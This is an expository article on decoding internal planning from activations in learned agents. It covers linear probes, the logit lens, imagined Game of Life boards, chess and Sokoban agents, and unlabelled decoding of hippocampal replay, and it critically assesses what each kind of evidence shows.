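# Decoding internal planning from activity in learned agents

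## What internal planning is and what decoding can show

An agent plans internally when, at the moment of decision, it works out possible courses of action and their outcomes and uses them to choose what to do. A chess player who sits still for a minute before moving a knight has probably done this. It is harder to establish whether an artificial neural network does, because training can also produce quicker ways of picking good moves, and these may lead to the same play. Decoding is one way to investigate. A researcher translates the numbers that a network computes while choosing an action into a description of states or actions that have not happened yet. How much this proves depends on what counts as a plan and on how much of the description came from the decoder rather than the network.

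### Agents, activations and decoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes anew for each input. A *learned agent* is a network that has been trained to choose actions, rather than programmed by hand with rules for choosing them. At each time step, it receives an observation, such as the layout of a board, and computes a probability for each available action. Its *policy* is the resulting mapping from observations to action probabilities, regardless of how the network computes them.

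The *hidden state* of a *recurrent* network is the set of activations that carry over from one step to the next. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a recurrent agent that runs its layers several times on the same observation before it acts. If s is the hidden state, i is the encoded observation and f is one pass through the layers, then the new hidden state after three passes is f(f(f(s, i), i), i). The extra passes allow the network to compute intermediate results, but the design doesn't determine how the network uses those passes.

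The agent's training was *model-free*. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, is broadly either model-based or model-free. A model-based agent has a *world model*, which predicts what follows from a given action in a given state, and often a search procedure that uses it. For example, the game-playing agent MuZero runs a tree search over a model it has learned. Model-free training builds in neither a world model nor a search procedure. It adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely, and no component is designed to predict how the environment will respond. A predictor might still form in the weights, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) call an implicit world model in *General agents contain world models*.

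A *decoder* is any mapping from activations in a network, or recordings from a brain, to a description of a state, an action or a plan. A *probe* is a decoder that a researcher trains on labelled examples while keeping the network under study fixed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes, which are among the simplest. For each possible label k, the probe learns a list of numbers w_k, multiplies it entry by entry with the activations g, and adds the products to get a score, w_k · g. It predicts the label with the highest score. If the label is the direction from which the agent will next enter a certain square, the researcher has to watch the rest of the episode to find the correct answer. *Unsupervised decoding* is the attempt to recover imagined states without such labels.

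### What counts as planning

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence what it does. They wrote the definition for a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The definition covers only planning at decision time, so it excludes an agent that practised on a world model during training but acts without consulting it.

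The second condition matters most and is the hardest to check. A network could hold a whole route in its activations and follow it exactly, even if no part of its computation had evaluated where the route leads.

Planning has a stricter meaning in reinforcement learning. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a textbook chapter, defines it as any computation that "takes a model as input" and produces or improves a policy. The model can be anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond, and planning can include practice on simulated experience between real actions, but the planning process must have a model to consult. Bush and colleagues similarly describe the usual definition of decision-time planning as using an explicit world model to find the actions with the best predicted long-run results. Their own definition drops the explicit model and requires only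 that the agent predict consequences in some way.

Under the strict usage, a model-free agent does not plan, because its design contains no explicit model, so there is no need to decode its activity to find out. The three conditions make this an empirical question. But that definition is somewhat vague, because the word "somehow" sets no minimum amount of foresight, so even a network that has learned to treat boxes in corners as bad has, in a thin sense, registered a consequence. The vagueness seems acceptable as long as a claim about evaluation comes with an account of what predicted what.

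Even under a looser definition of a world model, showing that an agent contains one does not show that it plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term applied to learned simulators, video generators and models of dynamics, and observes that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. Richens and colleagues define a world model more exactly, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They prove that an agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have such a model encoded in its policy, in the sense that an algorithm can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. They also point out that the proof does not settle whether the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else.

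Guez and colleagues prefer to define planning by an agent's behaviour rather than by what happens inside it. They doubt that a definition should exclude a deep network trained to copy a planner almost perfectly. By their standard, a planner should cope with an enormous variety of layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it gets extra time to think. This is sensible for someone who wants a capable agent, but it cannot separate two agents that behave alike and compute differently, which is the case in dispute. The category of "implicit planning" in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) has the same limit. It covers agents that show planning-like behaviour without a learned world model or an explicit planning algorithm, but it doesn't explain how they produce that behaviour.

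Research on language models defines planning differently. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require the model to have an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word later and to write a context the word fits. This causal requirement is strict, but the model does not have to consider alternatives, so one that only ever represented a single candidate word would qualify.

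### Four things in one small maze

Prediction, simulation, look-ahead and the comparison of alternatives are all often called planning. A maze with a single fork is enough to show how they differ. The agent is at the fork and receives the whole layout as input. The exit is three steps away through the left corridor and five through the right. Reaching the exit earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1, so the left route earns 7 and the right route 5.

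If the activations at the fork carry the information that the agent will be at the exit in three steps, they contain a prediction. The network can make this prediction without working through the squares in between, because it may have learned from many similar forks in training how they end. Prediction also does not require an action, since a network could predict where a ball rolling down the corridor will stop.

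In *mental simulation*, an agent steps an internal model through the intermediate states. While the agent is still at the fork, its activations represent the first square on the left, then the second, then the exit, and each representation depends on the one before. This order and dependence distinguish simulation from a bare forecast. A simulation can also run when there is no choice to make, since the same sequence might occur after the agent has already decided to go left.

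In *look-ahead*, the network represents a later state or move and uses it to choose its current move. For example, representing the exit at the end of the left corridor raises the probability of turning left. Look-ahead requires only one path, so the right corridor may never appear in the activations. The network also need not work through the left path square by square.

An agent that compares alternatives evaluates both corridors, getting 7 for one and 5 for the other, and uses the difference to decide which way to turn. Putting a wall across the second square on the left should then reverse its choice. The three conditions do not strictly require the agent to complete two routes and compare them, since it might form one route, find it blocked, and repair it. But a predicted consequence must still be able to count against a candidate route, and single-line look-ahead may not allow this.

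What the agent compares matters too. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, makes this point with three decision procedures, which we can illustrate by adding a coin worth 1 point to the first square on the right of the maze. A greedy agent looks one step ahead, finds a net score of 0 on the right and −1 on the left, and turns right. Beam search keeps several partial routes and ranks them by the points collected so far. If it is cut off after two steps, it also favours the right, which scores −1 while the left scores −2. An agent that evaluates where the routes end finds 7 on the left and 6 on the right, so it turns left. Beam search makes the same mistake as the greedy agent even though it considers alternatives and looks ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise treats the planning horizon and the awareness of branches as separate aspects,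 and a network could well be strong in one and weak in the other.

### Other ways to produce the same behaviour

An agent that turns left at the plain fork, without the coin, may have done none of this. It may have learned a heuristic, such as "take the corridor that starts towards the exit", which depends only on the present layout and happens to be right in most mazes. Bush and colleagues name complex learned heuristics as the main alternative to planning as an explanation in their own case. The two are hard to separate because most search procedures use heuristics to judge positions they have no time to explore.

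A stored response is cruder. The agent goes left because going left worked before in this layout or one very like it. Guez and colleagues test agents on puzzles newly generated for each episode, partly to make such memorisation useless. The problem is worse in animals. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* lists several strategies that can look like planning and that coexist in one brain: values learned by trial and error, repetition of earlier choices, and strategies based on working memory.

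Passive prediction is the most important alternative to planning when interpreting decoding results, because the network does represent the future but doesn't use it to choose actions. If a heuristic has already chosen "left", that decision and the layout together imply that the agent will soon be at the exit, and activations that encode both may also encode the exit. The prediction then follows from the choice, whereas planning requires the choice to depend on the prediction. Ordinary training can also encourage passive prediction. The agents of Guez and colleagues output an estimate of future reward alongside their actions, and training uses this estimate to stabilize updates to the policy. Information about how the episode will go is therefore useful to the network whether or not it affects the choice of action.

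### What each kind of evidence can reach

Decoding can provide evidence about the first condition. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes encoding evidence, about what information is present, from causal evidence, about what information the model uses. A probe that reads a connected route from the activations at the fork provides encoding evidence. In a recurrent network, a researcher can also decode after every pass, and may see a route grow, run into a wall and be replaced by another. This suggests that the network is evaluating routes but does not establish it, because a computation that settles gradually for some other reason could produce a similar pattern.

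Decoding results also depend on the probe and its design. The researcher picks the labels, and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that in much of the work on language models the researcher also fixes how many words ahead the probe looks. If the activations merely preserve the layout of the maze, a powerful enough probe could solve the maze by itself. A decoded world model may therefore lie in the agent, in the probe, or in the two jointly, an ambiguity that Richens and colleagues describe. An *input baseline*, the same probe trained on the raw observation, guards against some of these problems, and control tasks with random labels measure how much a probe can memorise. A failed probe does not prove that the network has no plan, because the network may encode its plans in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or in terms that nobody thought to label.

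Testing the third condition requires an *intervention*, in which a researcher deliberately changes activations and records what the network then does. Bush and colleagues add the probe's vector w_k to the activations g for a square, giving g + w_k. In the maze, this would mean adding the vector for "never enter" to the activations for the left corridor and checking whether the agent turns right. *Activation patching* instead swaps in activations from a run on a different input. With either method, it is essential to compare the results with those of random changes of similar size, because a large enough change will alter almost any network's behaviour. A vector that simply pushes the output towards "right" would also look as if it had altered the plan.

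Interventions can provide evidence about the second condition if they change a represented consequence without directly changing the route. For example, an experimenter could make the network represent a nonexistent wall on the left and check whether the decoded route changes before the agent moves. Richens and colleagues warn that using such tests to prove that an agent has a world model risks being circular, because expecting sensible behaviour after the change comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. This objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a particular decoded route steers the agent.

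Analyzing the weights is the most promising way to show evaluation, because evaluation is a process and the network must have machinery to carry it out. That machinery must take a candidate route, derive what follows from it, and use the outcome to strengthen or weaken the candidate. In the maze, one would look for connections through which a represented wall suppresses the route that runs into it. Large networks can rarely be read this directly, so Hanna and Ameisen use an approximation. They replace parts of a language model with simpler stand-ins whose features are easier to interpret, then trace how each feature affects the next. Their causal claims depend on the assumptions of that method.

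Brain recordings mostly provide decoding evidence, with no weights to inspect. The concept of planning applies well enough to brains. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* describes planning as simulating possible behaviours, then predicting and evaluating their outcomes. It adds that the brain must hold a selected plan until it is time to act, so a decoder may pick up a stored plan and reveal nothing about how it arose. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* acknowledges that its recordings cannot establish causality, and leaves open whether the circuit it studies simulates the consequences of actions step by step. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, call the brain's planning algorithms largely unknown and judge the available data insufficient for the more detailed questions about them. A recording from a monkey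 can therefore suggest what to look for in a network, but it cannot show that a network with similar activity is planning.

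## Decoding imagined states without labels

When an agent considers a state but never reaches it, researchers usually have no label for training a probe. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the need for labels by reusing the layers that many networks already have for turning internal activations into an output. If a network represents imagined future states in roughly the same way as real ones, those layers might turn the imagined states into pictures too.

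### Reading boards out of a Game of Life network

They tested the idea on Conway's Game of Life, where they could check the answers. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead on the next board. The first board determines all the later ones, so anyone who knows the rules can compute the boards the network should be imagining.

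The network has an encoder E, which turns the first board s_1 into a hidden state; a recurrent layer R, which updates that hidden state several times with the same weights; and a decoder D, which turns the last hidden state into a board. With three updates and three transitions of the game, training pushes D(R(R(R(E(s_1))))) towards s_4 and never uses s_2 or s_3 as targets. After training, the researchers apply D to the earlier hidden states, computing D(R(E(s_1))) and D(R(R(E(s_1)))). If the network works through the game one transition at a time, these boards should look like s_2 and s_3.

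Nothing in this training forces the intermediate hidden states into a form that D can read. The network could represent s_2 perfectly in an arrangement that D turns into noise. Wichers and colleagues therefore also train E and D as an *autoencoder*, a network that has to reproduce its own input. Skipping the recurrent layer, the pair must turn s_1 back into s_1, and the total loss is the average of the two errors:

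L = ½ (L_final + ‖D(E(s_1)) − s_1‖²)

Here L_final is the error on the last board. The added term ensures that D can decode an encoded real board. The method depends on the assumption that imagined states have the same format as encoded inputs, so that D can decode them too. There is some reason to expect this when all the updates share weights, because R has to process both E(s_1) and its own earlier output, and it can learn the rule just once if both have the same format.

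Decoded boards can still be blurred, with cells somewhere between alive and dead. To sharpen them, the researchers use *adversarial training*, a technique from image generation. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real Game of Life boards from decoded ones, while the decoder learns to produce boards that the discriminator classifies as real. The encoder and recurrent layer stay frozen during this stage, and the decoder trains on the adversarial loss together with the two earlier losses. The discriminator's feedback favors boards that look like Game of Life boards but gives the decoder no information about which board belongs to which hidden state.

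### The logit lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist had already introduced the same technique for language models in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and called it the *logit lens*. The language model GPT-2 converts each input token, a word or part of a word, into a vector (1,600 numbers long in the largest version), which each layer then modifies. A final matrix converts the result into a score, or logit, for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The logit lens applies this matrix after an intermediate layer instead, to show which token would score highest if the network stopped there. The middle layers usually produce a decent guess, which the later layers refine.

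According to the post, the lens works because each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a given direction in the vector tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. But a network could rotate the vector at every layer and still carry out the same computation, and the lens would then show gibberish. Even in GPT-2, the lens misses some information. In a text where the rare word "plasma" is about to recur, the model predicts it correctly, so it must have kept the word somewhere, yet the lens shows it only in the last layers.

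One finding casts some doubt on the assumption about formats. After the first layer, the guesses decoded from GPT-2 resemble the upcoming output and almost never the input, even though the model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. This difference would be hard to see in the Game of Life network, because its inputs and outputs are both boards and the autoencoder loss ties them together. It could matter a great deal in an agent that takes in a board and outputs a move.

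### Scoring the decoded boards

To score a run, Wichers and colleagues round every decoded cell to alive or dead and compare the resulting boards h_1, …, h_n with the true boards s_1, …, s_m. They leave out s_1 and s_m, because the network trains on those. The score is

Σ_i Σ_j f(h_i, s_j) / min(n, m − 2), with i running from 1 to n and j from 2 to m − 1.

The function f is 0 if fewer than 95% of the cells agree. Otherwise it is 1, or ½ if another decoded board has already matched the same true board.

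With three transitions and three updates, there are four true boards, two of them intermediate, and two intermediate hidden states to decode, so the denominator is 2. If the decoded third board matches s_3 and the decoded second board matches no true board, the score is 1/2 = 0.5. If both decoded boards match the same true board, the score is (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75. The score can exceed 1. With two transitions and three updates, there is one intermediate true board and two decoded boards, and the score is 1.5 if both match it.

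Matches count in any order because it isn't clear which boards should correspond when the network makes more or fewer updates than the game makes transitions. But when the two counts are equal, ignoring order discards the most informative fact, whether s_2 comes before s_3. A score of 0.75 also seems high for a network that produced one correct board twice.

With shared weights and the autoencoder loss, the mean score was 1.00 for two transitions, 0.99 for three and 0.93 for four. The three-transition score was only 0.56 without the autoencoder loss, and 0.40 with the loss but separate weights for each update. The latter result fits the idea that sharing weights keeps the format constant. These averages include only networks that had solved the task, reaching 99% training accuracy on the final board. When the numbers of updates and transitions differed, the scores were 0.73 for two transitions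 in three updates and 0.74 for three transitions in two updates.

The researchers also followed 15 three-step networks through training. On average, s_3 reached 98% accuracy 2,773 training steps before s_4, and s_2 reached it 5,533 steps before s_4. They suggest that the network learns the intermediate boards first because it needs them to compute the last one. Accumulating errors would produce the same order, since a network that applies a slightly faulty rule three times gets its first result right earlier in training than its third. Under either explanation, the order fits a network that works step by step better than one that computes the final board directly.

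This is decent evidence of mental simulation but not of planning, because the network doesn't choose or take actions.

### How much the decoder contributes

The adversarial results raise the most doubt about where the boards come from. Adversarial training doesn't change the encoder or recurrent layer, so any change in the score comes from the decoder.

| Game transitions | Network updates | Setting | Score before | Score after |
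|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | autoencoder, shared weights | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2 | autoencoder, shared weights | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | autoencoder, separate weights | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | no autoencoder, shared weights | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The jump from 0.15 to 0.71 occurred in networks that had to fit three transitions into two updates. These networks have only one hidden state between the first board and the last, and it may well fall somewhere between s_2 and s_3. Perhaps it held one of those boards in a format slightly different from the one D was trained on, and retraining corrected the mismatch. Or perhaps it held the information needed to compute a board, and the retrained decoder finished the computation. The score is consistent with both explanations.

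Another problem with the headline scores is that Wichers and colleagues tried the decoder with and without adversarial training on each run and reported the higher score. Picking the better decoder requires knowing the true boards, which nobody would know in the cases the method is meant for. The effect on the scores is probably not negligible. For two transitions in three updates, the two decoders average 0.58 and 0.65, while the main result is 0.73, all over 16 runs. The comparison also omits the configuration that scored 0.99, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed to that score.

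The autoencoder loss causes a different problem, because it changes the network under study. The score of 0.99 comes from a network trained to be readable, and a researcher would probably get a score closer to 0.56 on a network that wasn't. Work on the game-playing agent MuZero suggests that such changes can affect more than readability. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* reconstructs only the current board, whereas *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which MuZero also had to reconstruct future observations. MuZero's performance stayed about the same, but its learned model became more accurate. An agent trained to be readable might therefore play about as well as the original but imagine the future more accurately.

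In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) also trained MuZero with a decoder, using the true future observations as labels. Playing strength again changed little overall. Their agent was rated 1,089 in Go, against 1,000 for a version without the decoder, and averaged 359 points in the video game Breakout, against 383. The decoded Go boards were accurate a few steps ahead but blurred by the twentieth step. Because MuZero plans by design, the decoded images show how good its predictions are but can't help determine whether an unknown network plans.

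Several things still support the Game of Life result. The decoder was never trained on the true intermediate boards. An invented board could satisfy the discriminator, but it would fail the 95% test unless it happened to be the right one. Networks with one layer in the encoder and one in the decoder also scored 0.14 higher than networks with three layers in each, the opposite of what one would expect if the decoder were doing most of the computation. A single layer could not apply the rules to a raw board, because it would have to make a dead cell live when three neighbours are alive but not when two or four are, and one weighted sum with one threshold cannot do that. The hidden state may, however, contain partial results that a single layer can complete. With so few controls, any judgement is very tentative, but the 0.99 looks like evidence of boards in the network, while the 0.71 could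 come largely from the decoder.

One simple check is to shuffle the hidden states across games, so that the decoder's output for one game is scored against the boards of another. Another is to repeat the procedure with random weights in E and R. If adversarial training still produced correct intermediate boards with these weights, the decoder would have to be computing them itself.

The paper also gives no chance rate, though the rules allow a rough estimate. If each cell of s_1 is set at random with equal odds, copying s_1 would match about 55% of the cells of s_2, and guessing that every cell is dead would match about 73%. Both are far below 95%. But the researchers sometimes ran the rules for a while before taking their first board, to get interesting patterns, and settled patterns change little from one step to the next. A decoder that only copied its input could do much better on those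 boards.

### Counting cells and choosing chess moves

A companion post to the paper describes a harder version of the experiment, in which the network sees the first board and learns to predict how many cells will be alive several transitions later, without ever having to produce a board. The researchers train a decoder to reconstruct the first board from the encoder's output, add the adversarial loss, and apply it after every recurrent update. They also train the network to count the first board's live cells directly from its encoding, which encourages the network to keep one format throughout.

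Averaged over runs, the correlation between decoded and true boards ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the numbers of transitions and updates. These figures include the final board because this decoder had never trained on it. In one respect this is stronger evidence than the 0.99, since a network that only has to output a number has less need to store whole boards. However, correlation is a more lenient measure than the 95% test, and the post doesn't report the correlation for a decoder that copies the first board. For coin-flip boards, that correlation would be only about 0.12 after one transition, so copying can't fully explain the result in that case.

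The same group then studied a network that does choose between actions, a chess network of the AlphaZero type. It learns by playing against itself and outputs both a preference over moves and an estimate of who will win. Without changing its weights, they trained a decoder to recover the current board from the first layer, and the board after the network's chosen move from the last layer before the two outputs separate. They then applied the decoder to the layers in between, hoping to see boards that would result from moves under consideration.

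In their chess experiment, Wichers and colleagues mostly got the current board with pieces added or missing, apparently at random. In one example, a rook vanished and a queen appeared. Some layers decoded to legal queen moves, but not consistently, and adversarial training made no noticeable difference. They mention the experiment only briefly in the paper, as a limitation of the approach.

The post offers two explanations for the failure: either the network does not search, or the technique failed to find its search. The researchers lean towards the second. They argue that a network needs the exact position of every piece to choose a move, but it might plan in coarser terms, such as attacking on the king's side, and no decoder could rebuild a full board from those. This is plausible, but there are simpler possibilities. The middle layers might use a different format from the two layers the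 decoder was trained on, or the network might represent a candidate move without ever constructing the resulting board.

Decoding moves works better than decoding boards, at least in another chess network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero and obtained readable move preferences at every layer. Others had already found look-ahead in that network by different methods. The failure to decode boards is therefore very weak evidence about whether a chess network looks ahead.

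### Later uses of a network's own decoder

Later work has used the adversarial decoder less than the simpler method of reading intermediate states through a network's own output layers. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) applies the simpler method to problems that involve search. The paper introduces HRM, a recurrent network that solves mazes and Sudoku puzzles, and shows the solution the network would give at each intermediate step. In mazes, several paths seem to appear at once before the blocked and inefficient ones disappear. In Sudoku, the sequence resembles a search that backtracks from dead ends.

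This looks much more like planning than anything in the Game of Life, since there are candidates and some of them disappear. But the pictures don't show what removed them. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) decodes the same kind of intermediate grids and calls them "observational sanity checks rather than causal evidence". In one of its examples, from a related network called TRM, an early decoded Sudoku grid contains whole rows of fives. Such grids call for some caution because a decoder built to print digits will print digits whatever it receives. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that researchers can read task variables from both of HRM's hidden states, even though interventions suggest that the two have different roles.

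*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how much depends on the choice of decoder. It studies Huginn-3.5B, a language model that passes its hidden state repeatedly through the same four blocks before answering. Each state was decoded with the logit lens and with the *coda lens*, which first runs the state through the model's own closing layers. On an arithmetic problem, the logit lens decoded the state after the fourth block as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state as "6", "5" and "1". After the first block, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". Both decoders are built from the model's own parts, and neither was trained on intermediate results. A researcher who had tried only one of them could have concluded that half of these states contained no arithmetic.

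Lu and colleagues then tested whether the model calculates in steps. In a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, a model that calculates in order should represent the 6 before the 7. They used 67 problems that the model answered correctly and, for each lens, the most readable block. The intermediate and final results rose through the rankings together, with no early phase in which the intermediate result ranked higher. They found little evidence of step-by-step calculation, though they don't rule out a form of it that their lenses can't detect.

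*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) combines the logit lens with interventions to study a small model on a task whose intermediate states are known, as they are in the Game of Life. Each state is computed from the previous one by the rule s_t = (s_{t−1}·x_t + 1) mod 50. The model has six internal "thought" positions before it answers. When the task had one intermediate state, s_2, the lens showed it at all six positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

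They then changed an input that s_2 depends on and copied in activations from an unchanged run. This repaired around 80% of the wrong answers at the first thought position and around 70% at the second. It repaired none at the later positions, although the state was still readable there. In problems with four or more applications of the rule, only the last one or two intermediate states were readable. Knowing the intermediate states lets a researcher detect when a network skips steps, and the interventions show which of the readable copies the network uses.

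### Unlabelled decoding in the hippocampus

Neuroscientists have faced the same lack of labels, and one group solved the problem without assuming any format in advance. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. When a rat pauses, many of these cells fire together in brief bursts, often in an order that retraces a path, which researchers call *replay*. The decoder usually used for replay is trained on labels. It learns each neuron's preferred location while the rat runs, and researchers then apply that map to the bursts.

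Maboudi, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering temporal structure in hippocampal output patterns*, reversed the order by fitting a *hidden Markov model* to the bursts alone, without using the rat's position. The model assumes that in each 20-millisecond window the activity is in one of a fixed number of unobserved states, and that the next state depends only on the current one. They used 30 states for rats on a straight track. The model has a probability a_ij of moving from state i to state j, a firing rate for each neuron in each state, and a probability of starting in each state. Fitting adjusts these numbers to make the recorded bursts as probable as possible.

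The researchers matched states to places only after training the hidden Markov model. They took recordings of the rat running, worked out which state the model assigned to each moment, and noted where the rat was. Most states corresponded to a particular stretch of track. In an example session, the states located the running rat with a median error of 5 cm, compared with 47 cm when the positions were shuffled. A conventional decoder trained on running did slightly better, but the model had learned from bursts that filled only 1.8% of the rats' time on the track.

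The controls are more thorough than those for the Game of Life. In one, the researchers scrambled the moments within each burst while keeping together the neurons that fired at the same time. The model fitted the real bursts better than the scrambled ones, so it had captured sequences as well as groups of neurons that fire together. To judge a single burst, they compared its fit under the model with its fit under 5,000 versions of the model with shuffled transitions. A similar test on a network's decoded boards would take their order into account, which the Game of Life score does not.

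Decoding without labels also detected replays that the labelled decoder missed. In data from a rat that had explored two mazes on the same day, some bursts looked like noise when decoded with the place map of the current maze, but the hidden Markov model classed them as orderly. Decoding them with the place map of the other maze showed that they were replays of that maze.

The method is less convincing on individual bursts. Maboudi and colleagues asked people to judge which bursts looked like replay, and the judges picked 24%. With thresholds set so that the hidden Markov model and the conventional decoder flagged the same share, the two methods and the judges agreed with one another on about 70% of bursts. Two methods that each flagged 24% at random would agree on about 64%. The model also needs many bursts to learn from, so its quality depended heavily on how many a session contained.

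A replayed path may be a memory, a plan or neither, and a hidden Markov model has no term for the path's value or the choice that follows. But the model can be used to test the assumption behind the Game of Life method. Its states were learned from bursts of activity while the rat was still, yet they also tracked the rat's position when it ran, so activity during rest and running must share much of its format. Researchers could run the same test on a learned agent by fitting a model to the hidden states it passes through before acting, and only then matching the model's states to situations the agent has encountered.

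## Why a decodable future is not yet a plan

A probe trained on records of an agent's behaviour often predicts the agent's later positions or actions well. But it can do so even when the agent doesn't plan, as a simple case shows.

### A corridor, a cue and a wall

Suppose an agent in a long corridor moves one square to the right at every step, whatever it observes. If its position is x_t now, its position five steps later is x_t + 5. If a weighted sum of its activations, w · g + b, gives the current position, then w · g + (b + 5) gives the later one. A linear probe trained to predict the later position will learn this formula and make no errors, even if the agent doesn't represent the later square. The activations only need to encode the current position, because the probe learns to add the 5 from examples of how the agent moves.

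Suppose the corridor now ends in a fork, with a coloured light at the start. In training, a blue light always meant that the exit was on the left, and a red light meant it was on the right. The agent has learned to remember the colour and turn accordingly, so a probe can read the coming turn from the activations many steps early. An input baseline would fail because the light is no longer in view. An intervention would succeed, since replacing the memory of blue with a memory of red would make the agent turn right. The activations therefore determine a future action and guide behaviour, which comes close to meeting two of the three conditions for planning, but the agent has never evaluated where either branch leads.

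A researcher can test for evaluation by blocking the left branch with a wall that the agent sees from the corridor, while keeping the light blue. A planner should predict that the wall will stop it, and the decoded turn should change to "right" before the agent reaches the fork. Under the stored rule, the decoded turn stays "left" and the agent walks into the wall. The researcher should train the probe only on open mazes and then leave it fixed, because a probe trained on blocked mazes could itself learn to combine the colour and the wall.

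One success would not show that the agent plans, since it may have learned a slightly better rule, such as "follow the colour unless there is a wall at the entrance to that branch". Varying the obstacle helps, because a short rule is less likely to cover the consequences of a wall deep inside the branch, or of one that leaves room for a detour.

### Movement that predicts itself

Real agents move less regularly than the one in the corridor, but their movement can still be predictable enough to cause the same problem. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied model-free agents that forage on a 96 × 96 grid. Each agent sees a 9 × 11 window of squares around itself. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The network has a recurrent layer of 512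 units. It was also trained on an auxiliary task, with its own error term, of outputting the agent's current position relative to its starting point.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the hidden state h_t at every step and fitted a separate linear decoder, A h_t + b, for each time offset, where A is a 2 × 512 matrix. They fitted the decoders on the first 75% of each episode, tested them on the rest, and compared the error with a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement. The decoders beat the baseline at predicting positions relative to the starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future. They did no better than chance at predicting positions relative to the agent itself. The researchers take the result for positions relative to the starting point as support for long-range memory and planning.

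Slow movement could probably produce much of this result. A walker that takes each step in a random direction typically ends up about 10 squares from where it was 100 steps before. If it has already wandered over the whole grid, it is typically about 39 squares from the centre. A decoder that reads only the walker's current position would therefore locate it 100 steps later much better than a guess at the centre would, and would locate it 100 steps earlier equally well. The foraging agents cover more ground than this when they head for food, but they also spend about 26% of their steps asleep, when they cannot move.

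If "average displacement" means the distance an agent usually covers over the given offset, the baseline is equivalent to guessing that the agent stays put. This baseline is harder to beat, but a linear decoder can still beat it when the agent has no plan. Suppose that each coordinate has variance σ² around the starting point and correlation ρ with its own value some steps later. Guessing the current value gives a mean squared error of 2σ²(1 − ρ). Multiplying that guess by ρ, which pulls it towards the start, gives σ²(1 − ρ²), which is smaller whenever ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.5, the typical error falls by about 13%. The decoder can learn this adjustment from the data, and the foraging agents do sometimes return to their starting point.

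When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the auxiliary task, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance. That task requires only the current position, so the decoders for past and future positions probably relied on it. Agents trained without the task moved in much the same patterns, although they performed worse in large arenas. Their movements evidently did not require a future position that a linear decoder could read.

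The failure to decode positions relative to the agent also counts somewhat against a plan, since a plan for the next 50 steps should contain information about where the agent will go from its current position. But these coordinates depended on which way the agent's body was facing, and a linear decoder cannot generally correct for a direction that keeps changing.

Decoders for the past and the future relied on overlapping units, and the overlap shrank at longer offsets, which suggests that the decoders used more than the current position. The agent's recent heading would make the decoders' weights differ, because a decoder should add it for the future and subtract it for the past, but this doesn't obviously explain why they relied on partly different units. A more direct test would compare moments when an agent stands on the same square with the same heading but later goes to different food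 patches.

The agents' choices of patch suggest evaluation more strongly than the decoded positions do. In a statistical model of 7,978 decisions to revisit a patch, the agents favoured patches where they had seen more cows (their food) and met fewer predators. However, the variables in the model all describe earlier experience, so the agents could have made the same choices using a remembered score for each patch, without predicting the journey.

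### Agents that plan and agents that do not

If futures were decodable because agents plan, a planning agent's hidden states should be more useful for prediction than a non-planning agent's. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* makes this comparison in Sokoban, with four boxes per level. The explicit planner is MuZero, and the implicit planner is DRC, the recurrent agent of Guez and colleagues. The non-planner is IMPALA, a standard model-free agent, used here without recurrence. The paper calls it non-planning because agents of its type show no planning-like behaviour and usually do poorly on tasks that need planning.

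The researchers trained a separate neural network to predict each agent's next five actions, using up to 50,000 recorded steps, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40% when the predictor received only the board and the current action. It rose to 87% when the predictor also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers added hidden activations instead, which improved accuracy moderately.

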